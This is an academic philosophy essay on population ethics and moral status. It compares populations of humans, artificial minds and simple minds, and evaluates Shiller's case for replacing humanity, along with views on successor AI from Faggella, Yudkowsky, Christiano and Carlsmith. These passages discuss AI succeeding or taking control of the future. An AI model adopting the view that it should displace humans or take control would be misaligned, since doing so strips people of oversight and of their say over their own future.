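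One can try to exclude the dogs by saying that their potential comes from outside, whereas a baby's comes from within. McMahan thinks this is only a difference of degree, since a baby also needs years of help. Kagan could accept that some of these cases are awkward and still think modal personism fits our intuitions better than its rivals. *Moral Status, Luck, and Modal Capacities* (2021) argues that our intuitions support his view less than they first appear to. It is harder to explain why it should matter that someone could have been a person. Kagan hopes that someone will eventually find an explanation, but *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* gives reasons to doubt that anyone will.

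### What people actually think

Williams and Kagan disagree about ordinary moral thinking as well as about ethics. Williams thinks we treat being human as a reason in itself. Kagan thinks most of us aren't speciesists and care whether someone is, or could have been, a person.

The psychologist Lucius Caviola observes that people treat dogs as worth more than pigs, horses as worth more than cows, and cats as worth more than rats, with humans far above them all. This pattern conflicts with Kagan's tentative ranking, which puts dogs and pigs on the same level. If people cared only about mental capacities, they would have little reason to prefer dogs to pigs. They may prefer dogs because they live with dogs and eat pigs, which would be partiality, though not partiality based on species in general.

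Jaquet cites a paper by Wilks and colleagues called *Children Prioritize Humans over Animals Less Than Adults Do*. That finding counts against the idea that our preference for humans is fully formed from the start. Children may learn the preference from adults who eat meat and need to feel comfortable doing so. They may also come to understand, as they grow up, how much more a person usually loses by dying than an animal does. Only the first explanation should make us less confident in the adult view, and we can't tell from a difference between age groups which is correct.

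Experiments could also distinguish the two things the rescuer might mean. Researchers could describe a human and an animal with equal mental capacities and equal amounts to lose, then ask participants which one a human should save and which one a Martian should save. Participants who believe humans have a higher status should give the same answer to both questions, while those who believe only in partiality should say that the Martian has no reason to prefer the human.

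Whether Setiya's claim about rights is true does not depend on how many people accept it. Williams's position depends more on the results, because he appeals to a reason that we already recognise and denies that it needs any other support. Grau accepts that Williams has no real argument against someone who values sentience and rationality but not humanity as such. Williams can only tell her that her values have no firmer foundation than his.

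## Comparing populations and the argument for replacing humanity

The rescuer chose between a diver and a digital mind that both already existed, but some choices determine who will ever exist. Suppose an uncrewed ship is travelling to an empty planet, and its owners can instruct it to create one of three populations there. The planet's resources would support 10 billion humans with a lifetime welfare of 50 each, 100 billion artificial minds with 80 each, or a trillion very simple minds with 1 each. A life is worth living if its welfare is above zero, so even the simple minds' lives are slightly good for them. Suppose too that all three kinds of mind are certainly conscious and that we can measure their welfare on one scale.

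### Total, average and person-affecting views

On the total view, one population is better than another if it contains more welfare altogether. The totals are 500 billion for the humans, 8,000 billion for the artificial minds and 1,000 billion for the simple minds, so the simple minds are a better choice than the humans. On the average view, a population is better if it has more welfare per individual, so the humans, at 50, are a better choice than the simple minds, at 1.

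Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that the average view also implies the "sadistic conclusion", that adding miserable lives can be better than adding lives worth living. Suppose 10 billion humans already live on the planet, and the ship must add either the trillion simple minds or a billion tormented minds at −50. The simple minds would lower the average from 50 to about 1.5, but the tormented minds would lower it only to about 41, so on the average view the ship should create the tormented minds.

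Other views modify the total view. Critical-level views subtract a threshold from each life's welfare before adding up the results. If the threshold is 10, each human adds 40 and each simple mind subtracts 9. Variable-value views give each extra life less weight as the population grows, so they resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. A simple version multiplies average welfare by *n*/(*n* + 10 billion), where *n* is the population size.

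| View | Humans | Artificial minds | Simple minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 billion | 8,000 billion | 1,000 billion |
| Average | 50 | 80 | 1 |
| Critical level of 10 | 400 billion | 7,000 billion | −9,000 billion |
| Variable value | 25 | 72.7 | 0.99 |

All four views rank the artificial minds first, though they disagree about the simple minds. Someone who switches from the total to the average view to avoid favoring a planet of simple minds must still rank the artificial minds above the humans.

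On the simplest person-affecting view, however, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, and it isn't better for anyone to be created. None of the three populations is then better than the others, because nobody exists yet who could gain or lose. Jan Narveson summed up the attitude behind this view by saying that we are in favour of "making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". *Person-affecting utilitarianism* objects that impersonal views, such as the total view, treat persons as mere containers of good.

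The interests of humans already living on the planet count, so it would be wrong to kill them to make room for better-off minds. But if they all freely decide to have no children, this view gives us no reason to regret the humans who never come to exist. It therefore gives no reason to replace humanity, and no reason to keep humanity going except for the sake of people who already exist.

*The Welfare Economics of Population* (Broome, 1996) examines how hard it is to fit neutrality about new people into a coherent theory. For example, the owners might be able to create an artificial mind with a welfare of either 60 or 80. If creating it at either level is exactly as good as not creating it, then the two levels are equally good, even though 80 is plainly better for that mind.

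According to *Repugnance and replacement*, many person-affecting views would also, in principle, endorse killing humans against their will and replacing them with far better-off beings. The exceptions include presentism, the view that only those who exist now count.

### The repugnant conclusion and small minds

On the total view, the population of simple minds is better than the human one, which resembles what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Parfit's original version, which compares only human populations, is that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population whose lives are all barely worth living would be better. Parfit (2016) traced this to the simple thought that anyone's existence makes the world in one way better if that person's life is worth living.

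Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, starts with Parfit's problem and replaces its barely happy people with ants. In Parfit's problem, suppose a million people have a million units of pleasure each. Two million people with 999,999 units each seems better, and so does four million with 999,998. If we keep doubling the population and taking one unit from each person, we end with people who have one unit each. By then the number of people has more than 300,000 digits, so the example has little to do with any world we could create.

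Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, estimate that there are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects. If each had a millionth of the average human's capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experience, together they would have the same capacity as 10 trillion humans, more than a thousand times the present human population. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong take no stand on whether we should then give humanity a much lower priority or reject the principles that lead to that conclusion.

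Sebo assumes that only pleasure and pain matter, that we should add them up, and that we should produce the best total we can. Anyone who rejects one of these assumptions may avoid the conclusion. Sebo would rather accept it, since he thinks we should expect self-interest and our poor grasp of large numbers to make some true moral claims seem wrong to us. He adds that populations like ours are not special. A few enormous minds might see 10 billion humans as a repugnant crowd of small lives, while a vast number of tiny minds might see the same humans as utility monsters.

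Sebo doesn't conclude that we should start breeding ants. We know little about how to give insects good lives, and many small animals produce huge numbers of young that soon die, so a larger population might contain more suffering than pleasure. Humanity may also need to survive for anyone to create good lives in the distant future. These reasons are practical, and Sebo expects some of them to weaken as we learn more about small animals.

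There is also a direct argument for the repugnant conclusion. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, compares three worlds:

- World A has a million people at 100, a total of 100 million.
- World A+ has the same million people at 101, and 99 million others at 1, a total of 200 million.
- World Z has the same 100 million people as A+, all at 3, a total of 300 million.

A+ seems better than A, because the original people gain and the new people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because it has more welfare and shares it equally. If both judgments are right, Z is better than A. Huemer thinks we resist this conclusion because we imagine living in each world and prefer A, and that this preference isn't evidence of the value of the extra lives in Z.

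This argument doesn't reach Sebo's conclusion by itself. If the 99 million newcomers are insects, World Z contains them and a million humans, all at 3. To reach a world of insects alone, we must also assume that replacing a human at 3 with an insect at 3 makes the world no worse. Unitarians who care only about welfare will accept that assumption, but anyone who thinks humans have a higher moral status can accept Z and reject the replacement. Even then, the humans in Z are barely better off than if they didn't exist.

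Cato and Ishida (2022), in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*, consider giving each species its own threshold. A higher threshold may seem natural for humans because they can care about their own past and future. If it is 10 for humans and zero for simple minds, the humans in our example contribute 400 billion and the simple minds 1,000 billion, so the population of simple minds again ranks higher. Cato and Ishida show that views of this kind lead to an animal version of either the repugnant conclusion or the sadistic conclusion. Also ranking the species in strict order of priority avoids both, but they point out that this is speciesist.

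Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, note that the problem arises for any theory on which welfare matters at least when everything else is equal, not only for utilitarianism. Greaves describes proofs that no theory of population value can meet all the conditions that initially seem compelling. Partly for this reason, 29 economists and philosophers agreed in *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) that an adequate theory need not avoid the conclusion. So the fact that the total view favours the simple minds over the humans is a serious objection to the view, but doesn't refute it.

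### Shiller's argument

The artificial minds pose a different problem because their lives are better than ours as well as more numerous. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that once we can create beings like this, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them. In outline, he argues as follows:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we want, including consciousness.
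2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the failings that make human lives worse, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
3. The resources that sustain humans could instead sustain artificial minds with much better lives.
4. If a comparatively small sacrifice on our part would make future generations much better off, we should make it, even if this affects who will exist.
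5. Replacing humanity gradually would cost us comparatively little.
6. Therefore, once such minds are possible, we should replace humanity with them.

Shiller takes the first two premises for granted. The fourth is his Future Beneficence Principle.

Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do, and he leaves open whether refusing would be wrong. A right to decide what kind of children to have may permit us to keep having human ones. He doesn't want anyone to force replacement on people who oppose it, and he isn't proposing that anyone die early. Humans would have fewer children in each generation, or one generation would raise artificial children in place of human ones.

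It is hard to be confident of both assumptions at once. If artificial minds closely resemble ours, we have some idea of what would make their lives go well, but they may also share our failings. The more their makers depart from the human model, the greater the possible improvement, but the less we can rely on human experience to judge whether it is one. For example, a being that never grieves might be better off than we are, or it might be unable to love anyone.

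### From avoiding harm to creating better lives

Shiller supports the Future Beneficence Principle with his Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which says that we should not raise our own well-being if doing so lowers that of future generations by far more, even if our choice affects who will exist. Suppose we burn cheap fuel for a century. People will meet different partners and have children at different times, so many of those who suffer in the warmer world would never have existed if we had burned less. If their lives are worth living, we haven't made them worse off. Shiller expects many people to agree that burning the fuel is still wrong.

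He then argues that it is hard to accept this principle and reject the other. Shiller thinks the distinction between doing and allowing is highly suspect, so he is not persuaded by the objection that burning the fuel causes a worse future while declining to create better-off beings only allows one. Another objection is that we must not lower people's welfare but needn't raise it. He replies that when our choice determines who exists, we can do little to raise or lower any particular person's welfare. We can only choose a future with more welfare or one with less, and if we must not choose less, we should expect to have the same duty to choose more.

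This second reply works only if burning the fuel is wrong because it leads to less welfare than we could have had. It may instead be wrong because people in the warmer world may have flooded homes and too little food, and perhaps we owe it to whoever comes after us not to leave them in that condition. On this account, it is wrong to choose a future with welfare at 5 over one at 50, but not necessarily wrong to choose one at 50 over one at 80.

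We can compare the two explanations by imagining that burning the cheap fuel would only lower an extremely fortunate generation's welfare from 150 to 120. If this seems as bad as leaving people hungry, Shiller has probably identified what is wrong with burning the fuel. But if it seems much less serious, his Nonmaleficence Principle is too broad, and a narrower principle wouldn't support replacing humans whose lives are already good.

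Shiller also points out that most major policies will do some harm in the distant future. If benefits to future people had no weight, we could justify almost none of these policies. But benefits can make up for harms without giving us a reason to produce those benefits. Parents know that any child will suffer at times, and they reasonably think the good things in her life make it acceptable to have her. It doesn't follow that the prospect of a child enjoying her life gives a childless couple a moral reason to have her.

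He compares his view with Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. That principle applies to people who are going to have a child anyway, so it supports better lives more clearly than additional ones. In our example, replacing the humans with artificial minds adds 7,500 billion units. Raising 10 billion lives from 50 to 80 units each accounts for only 300 billion, and the other 7,200 billion comes from creating 90 billion more individuals. Someone who is neutral about how many individuals exist can therefore ignore most of the gain.

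### What replacement would cost the living

If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and 10 billion people would shrink to almost nobody in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years at 30 years a generation. Nearly everyone who wanted to be a parent could be one. Shiller adds that the last humans needn't be lonely because they would have their artificial offspring for company. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating such beings could even make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after our deaths.

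This makes the premise about cost more plausible than it first seems, but the plan depends on nearly everyone taking part. Suppose one person in a thousand, or 10 million out of 10 billion, ignores it, and each couple among them and their descendants has three children. The population would return to about 10 billion in 17 generations. Humanity would die out only if almost nobody in any generation refused, or if someone stopped the people who did. Shiller rules out coercion, so he can recommend extinction but has no reliable way to bring it about.

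The word "comparatively" is also unclear. If a loss is comparatively small whenever the gain is much larger, then even killing all 10 billion humans would be a comparatively small loss, since they would lose at most 500 billion units and the artificial minds would have 8,000 billion. Shiller plainly doesn't intend this, and a right not to be killed would rule it out. But if rights can limit what we should do for future generations, an opponent can ask whether people may also refuse smaller sacrifices, such as giving up the hope of human grandchildren.

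### Imperfection, improvement and diversity

Shiller considers three objections. One is that imperfections make our lives better, since overcoming difficulties is part of what makes a life worthwhile. He accepts that a life without obstacles might be happy but meaningless. But he thinks it very unlikely that humans have just the right amount of misery. He also points out that we don't teach children to mismanage money so that they will value financial security more. And if some flaws are good for us, we could give artificial minds the most useful ones.

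Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller answers that designing new minds will probably be easier than repairing bodies and brains that evolution didn't build for repair, but this is a guess about technology. He also answers that even perfected humans would need food, land and living space. If medicine raised the welfare of 10 billion humans to 80 each, their total would be 800 billion, still only a tenth of the artificial minds' total. But the artificial minds' total would be larger only because there would be more of them, so this answer won't persuade anyone who cares only about how well individual lives go. Improving humans also has the advantage of benefiting people who already exist.

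The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial minds could differ from one another far more than humans do, and that humans have greatly reduced nature's diversity. He also suggests that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. The humans created would have lives worth living and would otherwise never exist, so it isn't clear who would be treated unfairly.

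Shiller finally allows that we might keep a token number of humans, a concession that matters more than he suggests. If humans kept 1 per cent of the planet's resources, there would be 100 million of them at 50 and 99 billion artificial minds at 80. The total would be 7,925 billion, about 99 per cent of the total if we let humanity die out, and the average would fall only from 80 to 79.97. Even if Shiller is right about everything else, his argument gives us a strong reason to create the artificial population but only a very weak one to let the last humans disappear.

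### Reading the argument in reverse

Shiller admits that readers who are certain humanity shouldn't replace itself can treat his argument as a reductio and conclude that at least one of its premises is false. He suggests three points where they might disagree.

We might deny that artificial minds are possible, or that we could ever know we had created them. Shiller calls this very reasonable, especially the doubt about knowledge, but it leaves the moral question open in case we are wrong. On the total view, doubt alone also doesn't defeat the argument for replacement. If there were only a 10 per cent chance that the artificial minds were conscious, their expected total would still be 800 billion, more than the humans' 500 billion, despite a 90 per cent chance of a planet where nobody feels anything.

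We can reject the Future Beneficence Principle without holding that we owe future generations very little, a view that Shiller considers extreme and that few philosophers accept. Someone can think that we owe our successors, whoever they are, a world in which they can live well, and still deny that we must choose the successors who would live best.

Finally, Shiller suggests that humans have some value that an artificial mind couldn't replace. He mentions naturalness, which artificial minds lack by definition, but says that treating it as a chief virtue is ad hoc. Descent from us and a share in our history are more promising candidates, though artificial offspring might have those too.

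## Descent and shared history in judging the far future

Suppose a million years from now a distant planet will hold one of two civilisations. Either would have 100 billion members, each with a lifetime welfare of 80, and both would be equally rich in friendship, knowledge and art. One civilisation would descend from us, remember us and carry on work we began. The other would consist of aliens who evolved on the planet and never heard of us. Is the future with our descendants better?

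Someone who says yes might be making any of three claims:

- **Continuity with us is good from any point of view.** A Martian with no tie to either civilisation should also hope for our descendants.
- **Continuity gives a reason only to us.** We may hope for our descendants, but the Martian has no reason to take sides.
- **Continuity is a sign that the future will contain what is valuable.** It matters while we are unsure what the two civilisations would be like, but not once we know that they would be equally good.

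Descent, memory and shared projects need not occur together. Our descendants might forget us and care about nothing we care about. Aliens might find a human archive and spend a thousand years extending our mathematics. Artificial minds could remember us and continue our work without any of our genes.

### Conserving what already exists

*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Someone with this bias would refuse to burn a gallery's good painting in exchange for a slightly better one. A review of Cohen's collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes the bias as not absolute, so a large enough improvement could presumably outweigh it.

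Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount of value it has. A person may value it as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to her. A Martian could value a painting in the first way without having any tie to it. But if I treasure a chipped mug because my grandfather drank from it, I can't expect the Martian to treasure it too.

Mogensen writes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that some philosophers think humanity itself is something to conserve in this way. If they are right, we have a reason to resist Shiller's plan to replace humanity, even if our replacements would live better. This reason is harder to apply to the distant planet, because neither civilisation exists yet. We would have to say that our descendants would continue something that exists now, whereas the aliens would be new.

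The bias can also favour the aliens. If they were already living on the planet, it would count against clearing them away to make room for happier humans. The Martian should want to conserve both civilisations, and has no reason to think ours more precious.

Whether Cohen's bias toward existing value counts against non-human heirs depends on what we want to conserve. If it is our species, artificial minds would only be a replacement, like a new painting that arrives after we have burned the old one. But artificial minds could learn and continue practices such as mathematics or violin making, which people have always kept going by teaching them to newcomers.

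Sass (2021) points out in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that a consequentialist can also explain many cases like Cohen's without a bias, by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. The old painting may then be worth more than the new one. This doesn't clearly favor our descendants over the aliens. Our descendants' history would include Athens and the Moon landings, but for all we know the aliens' history would be equally significant, and then the extra value would be the same for both.

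Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, traces the reason to conserve things to our attachment to them. We become attached to things that are part of our lives, even some of fairly neutral value, and losing them hurts. This explains well why people alive today would have a reason to keep humanity going. Even the Martian should care about causing us that pain. But only people alive at the time of the loss feel it, and nobody now alive will be there in a million years. People could also become attached to artificial companions, and that attachment would be a reason to keep the companions.

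### Humanity as valuable in itself

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) compares two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that more happy people would then live. The other is that humanity has final value (it is valuable for its own sake), and sustaining it is the appropriate response to that value. Someone who agrees with Narveson that we should be neutral about making happy people can accept the second reason, because it doesn't require us to create as many people as we can.

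In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns discusses Frick's remark that we can cherish something without wanting "more instances of it". We want the Great Sphinx to last, but we don't need a second one. She objects that humans, unlike the Sphinx, die. Humanity is more like a forest, which we can preserve without planting other forests, but only if we plant new trees.

The value of humanity could be a reason for the Martian as well as for us, but it may not be a reason to favour our descendants over the aliens. Frick says humanity is special because of its capacity for complex language and rational thought, its sensitivity to moral reasons, its art, music and science, and its sense of history. The aliens would have all of these. If such capacities give humanity its final value, they give the alien civilisation final value too, and the Martian has no reason to prefer ours.

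Frick also imagines human generations that follow one another without knowing that any earlier generation existed, so that each starts from scratch. He thinks the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would not, so for him descent alone is not enough to preserve it. Artificial minds that studied our history and built on it would preserve something that these humans had lost.

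Other philosophers go further and would count such minds as humanity. Finneron-Burns reports that Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth, and that Toby Ord's definition includes any new kinds of moral agents we bring about. She disagrees with both and holds that humanity requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. In her examples, humanity is lost when a virus removes everyone's ability to reason, even though human bodies survive, and when machines take over all our arts and sciences but no humans are left.

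She admits that anyone who includes human bodies has to explain why bodies matter. She answers with Williams's distinction between what matters to the cosmos and what matters to us. We feel kinship with our own kind, so it matters to us that humans are the ones doing these things. This could justify our hoping for human descendants, but it gives the Martian no reason to hope for them. It also doesn't seem enough to support her conclusion that intelligent life without humans would be no better than human extinction. I can care more about my family than about strangers and still think a street full of happy strangers is better than an empty one.

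### Depending on those who come after us

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks how you would react if you knew that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. You would dread what would happen to the people you love. To set that dread aside, he turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. Everyone can still live a normal lifespan, but no one will come after them.

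Scheffler thinks people in that world would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do. Cancer research would suffer, because a cure may be decades away and few people would be left to benefit. He suspects that even reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might be less rewarding. But he thinks people would still want to escape severe pain, and friendship would probably keep much of its importance.

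He calls this the afterlife conjecture, where "afterlife" means only that other people live on after one's death. Everyone alive today will die before very long, yet we don't treat that as a crisis. If the infertile world would drive us to despair, then in some respects the existence of strangers who aren't yet born matters more to us than our own survival.

Scheffler argues that the prospect of extinction would still be catastrophic even if robots could keep the last generation comfortable, so the worry that nobody will look after them in old age doesn't fully explain why people in the infertile world despair. He also doubts that people who had always known they would be the last generation would be any better off than people who had expected humanity to go on, because he thinks they would lack confidence in their activities from the start.

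The conjecture is about our attitudes. Scheffler imagines a powerful being that could either restore future generations or give us a drug that made us falsely believe in them. Most of us would not think the two offers equally good, which suggests we believe the value of our activities depends on there really being people after us. That belief could be false. Even if it is true, the value of the aliens' activities would depend in the same way on whoever came after them. Scheffler's argument therefore gives each civilisation a reason to care about its own successors, but no reason for the Martian to care more about ours.

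*The Significance of Future Generations* (Altshuler, 2020) compares Scheffler with two earlier writers. Hans Morgenthau, writing about nuclear war in 1961, thought that people seek a kind of immortality by leaving works to later minds that can take part in them. Simone de Beauvoir argued that every finished project is only a starting point, and keeps its meaning only if other people can take it up. Neither idea obviously requires human successors. If I prove half of a theorem and an alien proves the rest, another free mind has taken up my project, though my neighbour's great-grandchildren may never look at it.

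In a footnote, Scheffler imagines that humans are about to disappear but a new species of non-human persons is about to appear on Earth. He thinks this might provide "some consolation", depending on what the new species was like and how its history related to ours. He doubts that it would seem as good to us as human survival, partly because we might not feel that we had a place in the new species' world. He regards these as empirical questions that are very hard to answer.

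Danaher is more optimistic. He argues that our lives get their meaning from the survival of beings who think roughly as we do, care about similar things and carry on similar projects, whether or not they have our genes. His evidence is that people in the infertile world James imagines despair over the absence of children who would have been no relation to them. This shows that the children needn't be our own, but not that they needn't be human, because James's characters are offered no other kind of successor, apart from the dolls and pets on which they lavish their attention.

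Danaher also says we should be no more worried that artificial offspring will lack feelings than that future humans will lack them. But the mimicry argument gives us a reason to doubt that artificial offspring will have feelings, and that reason doesn't apply to future humans.

None of this reaches very far into the future. Danaher reports Mark Johnston's complaint that Scheffler makes life look like a Ponzi scheme, in which every generation relies on the next to give its own life meaning. But Scheffler thinks we only need humanity to survive for a healthy and indefinitely long time after we die, not for ever. In the film *Annie Hall*, a boy refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart, and we laugh because that day is billions of years away. A cancer researcher needs there to be patients in the next century, but it is hard to believe that her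 work would lose its point if she learned that aliens, not humans, would be living on some planet in a million years.

### Artificial minds as our children

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be our offspring, and that we should expect to give way to them as parents give way to their children. The economist Robin Hanson also regards artificial minds as a kind of descendant. He argues that our biological descendants will also come to differ greatly from us, so people who fear that artificial minds will have strange values should fear much the same of future humans.

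Human descent may not keep the future familiar. A person from the Stone Age might find our values appalling, and far less than a million years separates us from her. But values that change through centuries of argument and experience are different from values that an engineer installs by mistake. We can accept that our great-grandchildren will disagree with us without accepting every way the disagreement might come about.

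Moravec's comparison with children also supports less than he wanted. Most parents give way to their children because they grow old, and they don't usually refuse to have a second child because the first is cleverer. If future humans and artificial minds are both our children, we have a reason to provide for both. Hanson's view gives us a reason to welcome artificial descendants, but not to stop having human ones.

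Daniel Faggella, who writes about artificial intelligence, relies less on descent from humans. He uses the phrase "worthy successor" for an artificial mind so capable and so morally valuable that we should be glad for it, rather than humanity, to determine the future of life. On this view, a successor's worth depends on its qualities, so an alien mind with the same qualities should be just as worthy as one descended from us.

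Finneron-Burns rejects any future of this kind that has no humans in it. A critic who doesn't share her definition of humanity can still ask how we would recognise a worthy successor. A system might outwit everyone on Earth yet feel nothing, or spend a million years pursuing a trivial goal its makers gave it. Its ability to take control would not show that it was worth making way for.

### Descent as a sign of what the future will contain

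That worry supports the claim that continuity is a *sign* of value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of artificial intelligence, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain almost nothing worthwhile unless minds that inherit human values in detail shape it. In his best-known example, a powerful mind shares nearly all our values but never gets bored. It might find the single best experience and repeat it forever, which would seem almost worthless to us.

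Yudkowsky is concerned with the inheritance of values, not genes. Artificial heirs who cared about friendship and discovery would pass his test, while human descendants who had lost interest in both would fail it. He also does not show that the alien future in our example would be worse, because we stipulated that both civilisations would be equally rich in the things that matter. If we had stipulated only that they were equally happy, he could reasonably ask whether the aliens' happiness consisted of one endlessly repeated moment, though a hedonist would answer that this makes no difference.

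In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Paul Christiano asks whether an artificial mind that didn't share our aims could still be a good successor. He separates this from the question of whether such a mind deserves moral consideration, since we might owe it kind treatment without wanting it to run the world. One reason he explores for handing over the future is reciprocity. If aliens would have been glad to see our descendants flourish in their place, perhaps we should be glad to see them flourish in ours. This reason depends on what the aliens are like rather than on their ancestry.

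The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines both sides of this dispute in his essays *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024). He takes seriously Hanson's charge that people who fear artificial minds may be treating them as a hostile tribe. But he thinks people can object to what a mind would do with the future without objecting to what it is made of. He also points out that the fragility argument may prove too much, because humans differ in their values as well. If any small difference could ruin the future once a powerful mind acted on it, we should fear a neighbour's ideal future nearly as much as a machine's.

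Given Carlsmith's point, human descent seems a weaker sign than Yudkowsky's argument first suggests, though still a useful one. A human child is born with a capacity for affection that took millions of years to evolve, and she learns much of the rest from people who already care about one another. Aliens who evolved in groups might have something similar, but we would have less reason to expect it in an artificial mind unless its makers knew how to put it there. In every case, the sign becomes less reliable over time, because a great deal can change in a million years.

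### How much continuity would have to count

On the planet with two equally good civilisations, even a tiny preference for continuity would favour our descendants. If we multiply their 8,000 billion units of welfare by 1.01, their total is 80 billion units higher than the other civilisation's.

The uncrewed ship in the previous section presented a harder choice. On the total view, the humans contributed 500 billion units of welfare and the artificial minds 8,000 billion. To favor the humans because of their descent, we would have to count each unit of their welfare more than sixteen times as much as a unit of artificial welfare. Few people would give that much weight to a compatriot's welfare, let alone to the welfare of strangers who don't yet exist.

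The figure of 16 comes mostly from the number of artificial minds. On the average view, which compares 50 with 80, a weight above 1.6 would be enough to favour the humans. The threshold would be about 2.9 on the variable-value view and 17.5 on a critical-level view with the level set at 10. A person who thinks human descent matters moderately could therefore favour the humans on one theory of population and the artificial minds on another.

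The extra weight must also depend on being human, rather than on continuity in general. If the artificial minds remember us and carry on our projects, they may deserve extra weight as well. Suppose we multiply human welfare by sixteen because it continues our history, and artificial welfare by four because it continues some of that history. The total is then 8,000 billion for humans and 32,000 billion for the artificial minds, so the artificial minds are ahead again.

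Frick thinks that humanity has value in itself, not that each human's welfare counts for more, so a multiplier doesn't suit his view. We could instead add a fixed amount for as long as humanity survives and flourishes. If people are still flourishing on Earth, the amount is the same whatever the ship does, so it gives us no reason to send humans. If the planet is humanity's last chance, the amount would have to exceed 7,500 billion units to justify filling the planet with humans. But it would have to exceed only 75 billion to justify keeping 100 million humans alongside 99 billion artificial minds, since that mixture has a total of 7,925 billion. The value of humanity is therefore a much better reason for keeping some humans than for giving them the whole planet.

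The example assumed that all these minds are conscious and that we know their welfare. If we instead treat descent as a sign of welfare, we might be certain that the human future will contain 500 billion units, but think the artificial one will contain either 8,000 billion or nothing. The expected totals are then equal if the chance of the 8,000 billion is one in 16, or about 6 per cent. Yudkowsky would probably put the chance much lower for a mind that nobody had carefully given human values. Someone who puts it at a half would have to prefer the artificial future, or explain why we shouldn't risk the whole future for a higher expected total.

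### What makers owe to the minds they make

Shared history can also favour non-humans. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) that if we create artificial minds with the same morally relevant features as humans, we will probably owe them more than we owe human strangers. We would be responsible for their existence and largely responsible for what they are like. Parents have similar duties to their children, and a god might have them to its creatures.

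Schwitzgebel and Garza reject the argument that artificial minds should be grateful to exist at all, so we may switch them off when they become inconvenient. They imagine a couple who raise a happy son for eight years, then kill him painlessly because they would rather spend the money on a boat. The parents explain that they would never have had him if they had been obliged to keep him for longer. The boy's good years benefited him, but they didn't give his parents the right to end his life.

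Suppose the explorers' company has built a colony of artificial minds on one moon, and humans whose ancestors left Earth ten thousand years ago live on another. Both colonies are losing power. Each will lose 1,000 units of welfare unless the company repairs it, and the company can repair only one. The humans are distant relatives of the people in the company. But the company chose to make the artificial minds, decided what they would need and put them where they can't get it. If the company has a special duty to either colony, that duty is to the artificial minds.

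The duty belongs to the company, so a passing Martian wouldn't share it and could decide by tossing a coin. The duty doesn't require the company to create such minds, and before the ship lands, the company owes nothing to the artificial population it might create there. But if it does create that population, it can't later neglect it on the ground that its members aren't human.
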